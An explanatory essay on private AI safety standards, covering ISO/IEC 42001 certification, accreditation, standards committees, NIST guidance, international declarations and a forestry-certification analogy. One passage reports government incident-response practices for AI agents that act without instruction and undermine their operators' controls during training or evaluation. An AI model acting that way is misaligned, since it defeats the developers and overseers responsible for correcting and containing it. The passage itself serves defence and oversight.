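# Private standard-setting for AI safety: certifiers, civil society and governments

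## Who writes, checks and enforces a private standard

A standard is a written set of requirements against which a product, process or organisation can be judged. Governments write some standards into law, but private bodies write many more. These bodies include engineering societies, industry associations, campaign coalitions and international organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies in Geneva whose standards cover subjects as varied as screw threads and software. Private standards are voluntary by default, but they gain force when a large customer demands them, an insurer uses them to set premiums or a legislature refers to them. In forestry, clothing and medical devices, such backing has given private standards a large part in how firms manage safety. Standards bodies,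 companies and governments are now building similar systems for artificial intelligence (AI).

ISO and IEC use the word "standard" only for documents that a recognised body has approved by consensus. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli apply it to any rule an expert body sets for the quality or performance of a practice or product. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi's study based on interviews with 50 specialists in AI standards, keeps to ISO's usage. The broader usage suits AI safety better, because companies also take guidance from groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Forum's technical reports often work much like standards, although no ISO committee has approved them.

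### Why private standards arise

Roberts and Ziosi list four problems that standards address, following earlier work by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Some standards make technologies compatible, as a common gauge lets trains run on different railways. Some simplify dealings between organisations, for instance by supplying a model contract. Others limit physical harm to outsiders, such as pollution, and others reduce friction between the laws of different countries. A railway gains traffic as soon as it adopts the common gauge, but a firm that adopts a safety standard bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to other people, so someone else has to give it an incentive.

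Buyers can reward careful firms only if they can tell them from careless ones. A hospital that buys an AI system can see the price and try the product for a week, but it cannot see how the developer tested the underlying model, what the results were, or how the system will behave in untested situations. If careful and careless sellers look alike, the careful seller cannot recover the cost of its care. Both the careful seller and the buyer can then benefit from an outside inspector who examines the system and reports the findings, provided that a careless firm would fail the inspection.

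Regulators have a similar difficulty because they often know less about a technology than the firms they oversee. Roberts and Ziosi observe that a government can draw on a standards body's expertise by referring to a standard in legislation, instead of recreating complex specifications itself. The European Union is doing this with its AI Act. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that the European standards bodies published the first standard for the Act in July 2026, on quality controls at providers of high-risk systems. Once the European Commission recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

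Trade adds a third pressure. Regulators have authority only within their own borders, so a company that sells in forty countries may face forty sets of requirements and would rather meet one. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages members to base their technical rules on international standards. It allows exceptions where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate, and countries use them. AI laws differ a good deal between countries. Bologa's CEPA article contrasts the EU's binding but partly postponed legislation with Britain's reliance on existing regulators, Japan's law to promote AI and the American mixture of existing law, state rules and voluntary guidance.

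These pressures make private standards useful without making firms adopt them. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said adoption of international AI standards was low, with a few exceptions. In other sectors, a dominant customer can force adoption, as a big retailer does when it accepts only certified suppliers. AI models are used in so many industries that few customers have that much influence. The British standards and certification company BSI (2025) found that 26% of the business leaders it surveyed were taking steps to align with the main AI management standard. That figure may overstate adoption, because BSI sells certificates and "taking steps" can mean very little.

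### Four tasks and who performs them

A working standard depends on four tasks: putting a problem on the agenda, writing the requirements, checking whether firms meet them, and imposing consequences on those that don't. Firms, campaign groups, certifiers and states have each done all four.

Campaigners put clothing factories on the agenda by publicising the conditions inside them. Governments set an agenda when they request standards to support a new law, and AI developers do so when they publish safety policies before any law requires them. Certifiers also set agendas. BSI warned in 2025 of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors, and it had a commercial interest in that warning. Many kinds of organisation draft standards too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, publishes benchmarks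 for AI systems, and the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups, wrote a code for garment companies. BSI is both a certifier and Britain's national standards body, so it represents Britain on the ISO committees that write standards and also sells checks against those standards.

The company itself, its customers, a hired certifier or a government inspector may check whether the company meets a standard. A labour-rights group may also do this, as the Worker Rights Consortium does when it inspects factories that make clothing for American universities. To enforce a standard, a certifier can withdraw a certificate, a retailer can drop a supplier and a campaign group can organise a boycott. These measures depend on the firm's wish to keep customers, so only a state can compel a firm that does not care about losing them. This is one reason so many private schemes come to rely on a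 public one.

### Checks, certificates and accreditation

The international vocabulary for this work, ISO/IEC 17000, sorts checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the supplier examines its own product, as when an AI developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities. In a second-party check, a customer or someone acting for the customer examines the product, as when a bank tests the same model before licensing it. In a third-party check, the examiner is a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. A certifier can be independent under this definition and still charge a fee, which the company under examination normally pays.

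Certification is a third party's written statement that a firm or product conforms to a standard. Accreditation is a further check, by an accreditor, that the certifier is competent and impartial. Companies often confuse the two terms in their publicity. On its page *Security & privacy*, OpenAI lists its ISO certifications under the heading "Our accreditations", although it is not an accredited certifier. In most fields accreditation is optional, so an unaccredited firm may lawfully sell certificates, and buyers have to look for an accreditor's name. Accreditors review one another under international recognition agreements. In Britain the government also appoints a single national accreditor, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

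### Procedures and performance

A certificate's value depends heavily on the kind of standard behind it. A performance standard sets a test and a pass mark. To check a crash helmet, a laboratory fits it to an instrumented metal head, drops it onto an anvil and measures the shock that reaches the head, which must stay under a stated limit. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, such as who is responsible for what, how staff identify risks, what they record and how they correct mistakes. The auditor reads documents, interviews people and samples records. This doesn't test the product itself, so a helmet maker may pass the audit with a bad helmet or fail it with a good one.

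The same management-system standard can cover a software company and a hospital, and it does not go out of date when the technology changes. A performance standard requires agreement on what to measure and how much is enough, which is often missing for AI models. Roberts and Ziosi examine fairness in language models and find that discrimination law varies between countries and that there is no universal formula for a fair output. A 2024 ISO/IEC technical specification describes statistical measures of bias, but it was not written specifically for language models.

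The early arrival of AI certificates is a little surprising. For *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, spoke to experts in aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and other fields. In those fields, certification was consistently among the last parts of the system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. CDEI cautioned that voluntary certification might not yet be a sound basis for trust in AI because many AI standards were still in draft.

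### One certificate, link by link

In December 2023, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management-system standard for AI. According to CEPA's summary, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. The standard applies both to developers of AI and to organisations that only use it. ISO wrote the standard but leaves inspection and certification to private certifiers.

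ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general requirements for any body that certifies management systems. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements specific to AI (ISO, 2025). Its published contents cover conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, surveillance after certification, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. A mandatory annex governs how long an audit must take. In the final draft, that calculation draws on the number of people who work on the AI life cycle and on adjustment factors. Headcount is a sensible guide to how many interviews an auditor needs, though a small team can build a very hazardous model.

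Accreditors assess the certifiers. During its pilot programme, the accreditor UKAS watched certifiers' auditors at work in Britain, the United States, China and India, a process called witnessed assessment. The first group had seven certifiers and the second had twelve more. BSI announced on 17 November 2025 that it was the first to gain accreditation. Some later accounts, including CEPA's, date the accreditation to January 2026, the month in which the British Measurement and Testing Association reported it in *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026).

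BSI's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 was the first from UKAS, though that article calls it the world's first. According to IBM, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditor, had recognised the certifier Schellman in 2024, and BSI already held accreditation from the Dutch accreditor. In its announcement, UKAS cites ISO/IEC 17021-1 as the basis for its decision and does not mention ISO/IEC 42006, so it is unclear how far it considered the newer requirements for AI auditors.

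The chain ends with the certified company, in this case Accelleo, a British firm that supplies AI to the defence sector. It received its certificate from BSI on 22 April 2026. According to BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026), the audit covered governance, risk management and project delivery, and the certificate extends to Accelleo's advisory services, AI technologies and computing infrastructure. The announcement does not name the accreditor behind the certificate. BSI had three accreditors by then, having added ANAB in March (BSI, 2026).

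Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have gone through the same process. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system under ANAB accreditation. ISO published the special requirements for AI certifiers six months later. OpenAI says its ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers its models and its consumer and business products.

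A buyer can learn from such a certificate that an outside auditor examined the company's management of AI, within a stated scope, and found that it met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. If the certifier is accredited, another body has checked its competence and impartiality. Under the general rules, the certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year, so the company has to maintain its management system. The scope is worth reading carefully because a company may certify only part of its business. Microsoft, for example, refers customers to a certificate and audit report for Microsoft 365, under which its Copilot assistant undergoes regular audits.

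The buyer learns very little about the model itself from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard contains no test that a model must pass and no limit on dangerous capabilities. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks that it has such criteria and applies them. Two developers could hold identical certificates even if one's model writes working malware on request and the other's refuses. CEPA notes that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias.

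BSI's *Management System Standard Certification* forbids clients to put its management-system mark on products, and Bureau Veritas, another large certifier, reminds its clients that the mark covers their management system, not their products. Companies are less careful about this distinction in their publicity. IBM presents its certificate as validation that Granite, its family of models, follows recognised best practice for safe and responsible AI. It adds that the process took under three months and found no non-conformities. Without seeing the audit report, an outsider cannot tell whether that result reflects a well-run company or an undemanding audit.

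### The governance triangle

Abbott and Snidal's "The Governance Triangle" (2009) maps such arrangements on a triangle with states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at its corners, placing each scheme according to who governs it. The triangle has seven regions: one for each kind of actor alone, one for each pair, and one in the middle for all three. Some of the examples below are more recent than the model.

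| Who governs | Example | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|
| States | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A government agency wrote it, and firms may ignore it |
| Firms | Frontier Model Forum reports | AI developers run the association that publishes them |
| NGOs | Clean Clothes Campaign code | Labour groups wrote it for garment companies to adopt |
| States and firms | ISO/IEC 42001 | National bodies, some of them public agencies, approve a text that experts from industry help to draft |
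| States and NGOs | Standard for nature-based solutions of the International Union for Conservation of Nature | Governments and NGOs make up most of the union's membership |
| Firms and NGOs | Forest Stewardship Council | Timber companies and campaign groups share the votes |
| All three | Kimberley Process for rough diamonds | Governments run it, with industry and campaign groups as observers |

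Some of these placings are open to argument. ISO/IEC 42001 moves towards the firms' corner if one thinks that company experts dominate the drafting.

Abbott and Snidal also use the triangle to explain why so many schemes are joint ventures. They argue that an effective scheme needs independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity, and that no single kind of actor has them all. Firms know their own operations and can change them, but they cannot oversee themselves independently. NGOs can be independent but rarely have access to factories. States can compel firms to comply, but only within their borders. By these criteria, the chain behind ISO/IEC 42001 has strong expertise but weak representation. An NGO can take part in the drafting through a national body or a liaison organisation, but it has no regular role in the audits.

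### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

The triangle shows who governs a scheme but not how one body acts on another. Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Snidal addressed this in 2017 with the regulator-intermediary-target model. A regulator makes rules, a target has to follow them, and an intermediary helps to interpret the rules, monitor the target or verify its claims. The regulator need not be a state. In the chain just described, ISO is the regulator, BSI the intermediary and Accelleo the target. UKAS is also an intermediary, with BSI as its target. Notified bodies, which EU member states designate to check products, are intermediaries for a public regulator, and so would be the independent verification organisations proposed in California's SB 813.

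An arrangement with three parties can fail in more ways. Scholars of regulation have long worried about capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. A target that cannot capture the regulator may still be able to capture the intermediary, particularly if it chooses and pays that intermediary. The regulator may notice late or not at all, because it relies on the intermediary for information.

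One body can also hold different positions in different chains. When a legislature writes an ISO standard into law, ISO becomes the intermediary and the legislature the regulator. For advanced AI, Roberts and Ziosi propose that established standards bodies such as ISO keep to "trailing-edge" problems, on which experts broadly agree, and partner with newer, faster institutions that write detailed technical specifications for the "leading edge". These institutions would act as ISO's intermediaries. ISO could then keep setting requirements for how a developer manages risk, while most of the tests a model has to pass would come from elsewhere.

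## How standards are written, and who has a say

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies such as BSI. The American member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), runs the secretariat. A company or charity that wants to change a draft normally has to persuade its national body first, and the committee then works through a fixed series of drafts and votes. Roberts and Ziosi's proposal that ISO leave fast-moving questions to other institutions makes more sense given how many steps this process has.

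### From proposal to publication

A national body usually starts the process by proposing a title and scope and explaining why the standard is needed. Countries that have committed to active participation in the committee then vote. Under ISO and IEC's general rules, the proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and in a large committee at least five countries must promise to supply experts. This requirement screens out proposals that have wide support but too few countries willing to work on them.

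The committee gives the project to a working group. National bodies nominate the group's experts, who act in a personal capacity, not on their countries' instructions. The experts write working drafts until one is ready to circulate. Each national body then consults a "mirror committee" of interested people in its own country and sends back comments, often line by line. The working group has to deal with every comment.

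Members then vote on the Draft International Standard over twelve weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the active members voting support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If the working group makes technical changes after that, members vote on a final draft over eight weeks. ISO then publishes the standard, and at least every five years its members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

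The committee is supposed to reach consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement with no sustained opposition on matters of substance from any important group concerned. Mueller and Yoo (2025) show how little this protects a minority in *Taking Standards Seriously*, the fullest recent defence of private AI standards. In their example, civil-society groups make up 15% of a committee's participants and most of them object to a decision. The committee could still declare consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and it had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each class of participant instead, which would give civil society something close to a veto.

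ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. At that pace, a standard proposed in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have been published around the end of 2025. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, contrasts years of balloting with laboratories that revise their designs within months. He adds that much of the delay is deliberate, because a committee needs time to consult people who disagree. The delay is a bigger problem for technical tests than for management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

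### Who sits on the committees

ISO does not pay the experts, so their employers cover salaries and travel. The work continues online between meetings. Mueller and Yoo, citing Büthe and Mattli, report that large companies commonly employ people who work only on standards. These specialists can answer every incoming proposal and submit many of their own. Their salaries are a small expense for a firm if they save it one product redesign, but a charity has no such saving to offset the cost.

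Each country has a single vote in SC 42, but a multinational can put employees on the mirror committees of several countries and make the same case in each. Consumer and civil-society groups can also join a mirror committee if the national body's rules allow it, and international groups can apply for liaison status. Liaison organisations can comment on drafts but can't vote, so they have to lobby the national bodies that can. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that restrictive eligibility rules, heavy demands on time, complicated procedures and industry dominance hindered consumer and civil-society groups' participation, as did the groups' own lack of awareness and interest.

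ISO lists the countries in SC 42 but does not break down its experts by employer. The best-known count concerns JTC 21, the European committee that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and roughly a tenth came from civil society. Such figures are only a rough guide to influence, because a few people usually do most of the drafting and a consultant may or may not be representing a client.

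Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011) explains why firms think it worthwhile to help write standards. An international standard may benefit everyone by opening markets, but not equally. A firm whose products already meet the standard has nothing to change, while its rivals must pay to adapt, so every firm would like its own practice to become the standard. Büthe and Mattli argue that success depends heavily on learning of a proposal while its text can still change and on having an effective voice in the committee.

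National institutions affect which firms have these advantages. In most European countries, a single standards body heads an orderly national system. This matches ISO's structure, so firms get information in time and their views reach ISO. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and its firms often got involved late or were poorly represented. In accounting the positions were reversed, because the United States had one dominant standard-setter and Europe was divided. Büthe and Mattli's survey of American and European firms supported their account of product standards.

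The national part of this argument probably matters less for AI, since the leading American developers have staff in many countries and ANSI runs the secretariat. The part about adaptation costs fits AI well. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO's older standard for information security, so a large technology company with an information-security certificate could reuse much of its existing system. A start-up or hospital without one had to build its system from nothing.

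### The case for consensus standards

Mueller and Yoo compare private standards with the regulation governments actually produce. They argue that private bodies have more expertise, respond faster, allow more experimentation and work across borders more easily, though they do not claim that private standards are ideal.

Mueller and Yoo argue that industry has expertise that regulators lack, because new AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year in the private sector, which no regulator can match, and because developers see their systems fail before anyone else does. They answer the objection that industry experts will write rules that suit industry by arguing that chip makers, cloud companies, model developers and the firms that build on their models want different things and so restrain one another. They add that large firms also dominate public rule-making.

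Rivalry between firms may well stop a clause that favours chip makers over everyone else, but it does not protect against a clause that suits every firm. One example is the clause in ISO/IEC 42001 that lets a company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. This does not prove that industry captured the standard, because a standard that covers both hospitals and software companies could hardly set one limit for all of them. But it does mean the public has to look elsewhere for a limit on risk.

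Mueller and Yoo give good examples of legislatures falling behind the technology. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act assumed that each system would serve a particular use, and lawmakers had to rework it after ChatGPT came out. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A few months later, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computing power, although analysts dispute estimates of its training cost.

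Mueller and Yoo's history of the internet, however, is a reason to doubt ISO's approach. In the 1980s ISO designed a set of network standards in advance, with the support of many governments, and engineers found them needlessly complicated. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open association of engineers, approved protocols only after seeing them work, and its protocols were the ones widely adopted. If AI evaluation followed that example, several evaluators would try a test before anyone standardised it. Mueller and Yoo admit that the public may face avoidable dangers during the experiments.

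Mueller and Yoo also have to explain why firms would adopt a standard that costs money and brings no quick return, such as one on bias. They rely partly on the fear of bad publicity and partly on the courts, which may treat compliance with an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care. Their main answer is that firms will behave well to keep regulators away. This is the weakest point in their case, at least in the United States, because the second Trump administration's hostility to regulatory agencies makes the threat of regulation less believable. They cite the same hostility as a reason to prefer private standards, which need fewer officials.

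### Paywalls, vague wording and value choices

Mueller and Yoo object to the price of ISO standards. ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs, about $250 in mid-2025. That is little for a company seeking a certificate, but it may matter to a journalist or small charity that wants to know what the certificate means. Standards also refer to other standards, which adds to the cost. Schiff describes a "rabbit hole" in which each document an organisation must follow points to more, and he doubts that many organisations look up every reference. Expert guidance can be free to readers, as NIST's AI guidance is, but someone still has to fund the drafting.

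Vague wording is a harder problem. ISO and IEC have published technical reports on bias and on the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they cope with altered or unexpected inputs. Schiff cites both as documents that raise expectations about performance but often set no numerical threshold. A developer can follow such a report and still be unable to tell whether its model is good enough. Adding numbers would not settle the matter either, because there is no universal formula for fairness, as Roberts and Ziosi found.

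In a technical committee, the person who chooses the measure is often an engineer. For example, MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark tests chat models on twelve kinds of hazard. In its first version, most grades depended on how often a model gave unsafe answers compared with a set of reference models. A "good" grade therefore meant roughly as safe as existing products, and the public might have preferred a different threshold. Mueller and Yoo accept that technical standards contain such judgements. They would address them by including more kinds of people in the process, but that still depends on who can afford to attend.

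### More than 500 AI standards

Competition is supposed to sort good standards from bad ones. Mueller and Yoo give the example of Wi-Fi, which many people once expected to lose to Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to local networks. Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range, which users noticed at once. Users have no comparable way to tell that one AI safety standard is better than another, so firms may choose the cheapest.

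There are many AI standards to choose from. In his study, Schiff analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a database run by the Alan Turing Institute in London, and sorted them by sector, subject, type and publisher. ISO and IEC together, the engineers' association IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union had more than 50 each. The entries represent fewer than 517 separate standards, because some are versions of the same document and others are still in progress. A large number of standards is not alarming in itself. An earlier study that Schiff cites identified over 250 technical standards in a single laptop, but those mostly cover different parts and functions, whereas many AI standards cover the same ground.

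IEEE's 7000 series is an example of overlapping standards. It has more than a dozen projects on subjects such as bias, transparency, privacy and well-being. A company may follow one, several or all of them, or apply for IEEE's separate certification scheme, but IEEE offers no tool for choosing among them. A company's ethics team may pick one standard, its risk managers another and its data scientists a third.

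Schiff sees duplication as one of five problems. The others are the difficulty of turning contested ideas such as fairness into technical requirements, the voluntary status of most standards, the slow pace of revision, and disagreement among interest groups and rival states. He thinks these problems make one another worse. When adoption is voluntary and there are many standards to choose from, a firm can pick an easy one and advertise its compliance. His count shows how the standards are distributed but not that they fail, and for that claim he relies on earlier research and argument. He recommends closer cooperation between standards bodies, shared drafts, and "living" standards that committees update as the technology changes. Frequent updates would make certification harder, since a certifier needs a stable text to audit against.

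### NIST and its AI centre

Bodies outside the ISO system have written most of the guidance on catastrophic risk from frontier models. NIST is among the most important, and it works differently from SC 42. It holds workshops, publishes drafts, invites comments from anyone and then decides the final text on its own. Its 2024 generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework lists twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its January 2025 draft on the misuse of powerful models discusses such dangers at length.

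NIST's centre for work on frontier models began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies issued ten practices that the centre had helped to develop. ExecutiveGov reports in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* that the practices concern AI agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The practices call for developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

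These practices followed a NIST workshop held about five months earlier, in May. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society attended, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This gave NIST much of the expertise that Mueller and Yoo value, though companies had no vote. Companies can ignore the practices, and no certifier checks whether they follow them.

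On 24 November the centre asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example to plan a cyberattack. If evaluators measure it in different ways, nobody can compare their results, so an agreed method would be useful well beyond the United States.

The centre's ability to keep up such work is less certain. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, although it continued to issue general guidance. Two unnamed former officials said the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White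 House office. Critics fear this will lead to political interference, while others hope it will bring the centre more money and influence. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it. The framework is therefore harder to examine than even a standard behind a paywall.

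### Developers, safety institutes and China

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a series of technical reports in 2025 on how developers can put their safety policies into practice. The reports cover tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and assessments by outsiders, with particular attention to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The companies know this subject better than almost anyone. They can publish quickly because they don't hold national ballots, but outsiders have no vote on the text. The reports also describe practices that many of the companies already follow. In Büthe and Mattli's terms, the companies have made their own habits the standard and face few costs of adaptation.

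Government AI safety institutes have concentrated on evaluation methods. Britain's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, free of charge in 2024. If enough evaluators use the same software, their practices can become a standard without any committee's approval. Several governments also set up an international network of institutes in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests to see why their results differ. No institute can require a foreign developer to use its methods.

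China gives its national committees a more direct role. The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI services in 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 kinds of risk and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must be acceptable. Many of the listed risks concern content that the Chinese state prohibits, so these precise requirements rest partly on political choices. TC260 treats catastrophic risk mainly in a separate document, its AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2025 version discusses weapons and loss of control over AI but sets no comparable pass marks.

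### How trade law gives a standard force

The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade can give a private standard legal weight abroad. If a government bases a technical regulation on a relevant international standard, for a legitimate purpose such as safety, the regulation is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that departs from the standard may have to defend its choice before a WTO panel.

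The leading case concerned tinned sardines. The EU allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as "sardines". The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, permitted the name for other species with a suitable qualification, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exported one of those species, complained and won in 2002. The EU's law was judged against the Codex standard, even though that standard was voluntary and Codex could not impose it on the EU.

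In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a document qualifies as an international standard only if it comes from a body open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. ISO and IEC should pass this test easily. The Frontier Model Forum almost certainly fails it because it admits only companies that meet its criteria, as does NIST because it is a national agency. Trade law therefore offers the least support to the documents that cover catastrophic risk most fully.

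The agreement is also limited to goods. A robot with AI is plainly a good, but a chatbot that runs on servers in another country looks more like a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are looser. Enforcement has weakened too, because the WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019.

### The 2026 call for common standards

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories called for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They said governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards,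 enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The number of countries supporting the statement later rose to nearly 30, according to Finland's foreign ministry, cited by Jefferson Public Radio in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

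Britain and France did join a narrower agreement on 9 November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published the next day. Its signatories were nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. The declaration mentions the international network of institutes as a way to make methods comparable. Its commitment on outside evaluation is weaker than the September demand, because developers are to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

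These signatures leave open which tests a model should pass and who is qualified to run them. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, which would partly answer these questions. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that it would be very hard to create an international evaluation framework before the United States had its own.

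## How campaign groups and buyers make firms accept a standard

Governments have failed before to turn a shared concern into binding rules. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, many of them wanted a treaty to protect forests. Developing countries asked for more foreign aid in return for setting forest aside, richer countries resisted, and the summit ended with a non-binding statement of principles. In 1993, environmental groups worked with timber traders and community organisations to found a private alternative, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for forest management and lets producers label wood from forests that meet them.

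### The Forest Stewardship Council and its rivals

The FSC's members vote in three chambers, for economic, social and environmental interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes, and within it members from richer and poorer countries carry equal weight. Neither timber companies nor environmental groups can pass a rule by themselves. Civil society is much stronger in the FSC than in ISO, where a charity must first persuade a national standards body.

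Independent certifiers check each forest against ten principles on subjects such as workers' rights, indigenous peoples' rights and environmental impact. A certificate lasts five years, and the certifier inspects the forest every year. Sawmills, manufacturers and traders need a separate chain-of-custody certificate so that the wood can keep its label from the forest to the shop.

A forest owner pays for certification and gains little unless buyers ask for the label. Campaigners therefore targeted retailers, because shoppers know them by name while few can name a logging company, and because a retailer with many suppliers can easily drop one. In 1999, after a campaign by the Rainforest Action Network, the American chain Home Depot promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests and to prefer certified wood.

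In Chile this pressure reached the companies that were clearing the forest. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, describe how the campaign group ForestEthics advertised in the *New York Times* in September 2002, urging Americans to buy Chilean timber only if it was FSC-certified. Home Depot then helped arrange meetings between environmental groups and Chile's two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC. In 2003 the two companies, Home Depot and ten environmental groups signed the Joint Solutions Project, an agreement in which the forestry companies promised not to clear natural forest on their land. Chile's own native forest law passed only in 2007, after 15 years in parliament.

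Forest owners and timber companies responded to the FSC by creating their own schemes. The American industry set up the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, and European forest owners founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999. PEFC endorses national schemes and now covers considerably more forest than the FSC. Chile's main forestry trade association developed one of these schemes, CERTFOR, with several quasi-governmental agencies but no environmental groups. Competition between schemes can weaken standards, because an owner may choose the easiest label. Early reviewers thought CERTFOR's protection of natural forest weak, but Heilmayr and Lambin suggest that the FSC's presence helped to make the final version stricter. Arauco and CMPC first backed CERTFOR and later sought FSC certification as well, after environmental groups kept criticising the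 industry scheme.

The political scientist Benjamin Cashore calls such arrangements "non-state market-driven" governance. A government may encourage the scheme, but it does not compel anyone to join. The scheme's authority comes from buyers along the supply chain, who can refuse uncertified goods or pay more for certified ones. In *Governing Through Markets* (2004), Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom compared forestry in several countries and found that firms that depended on demanding export markets were easier to pressure. This authority lasts only while buyers keep asking for certification, and a producer may be able to sell uncertified wood to someone who doesn't ask.

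### Effects on forests in Chile and Mexico

Firms that join a voluntary scheme usually differ from firms that stay out, so a simple comparison of the two groups is weak evidence of what the scheme achieved. Heilmayr and Lambin therefore matched properties in the three Chilean schemes with similar properties outside them, using features such as land quality and location. They measured the share of natural forest that owners converted to pine or eucalyptus plantations each year, and compared how it changed in each group between 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. This method, matched difference-in-differences, removes any fixed differences between the groups, including unmeasured ones.

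Together, the schemes lowered the annual rate of conversion by about a third of a percentage point. The margin of error was nearly as large as the estimate, so the rate fell by somewhere between 2% and 23%, and in one robustness check the combined effect was not statistically significant. The results for individual schemes were clearer. FSC certification alone cut conversion by 0.87 percentage points a year and the Joint Solutions Project alone by 0.51, while CERTFOR alone had no significant effect. All three schemes banned conversion, so even FSC's result fell well short of full compliance, although the second period includes some years before the schemes began. In total, the schemes saved about 3,800 hectares of natural forest, while owners in the study converted 124,000 hectares over the 25 years.

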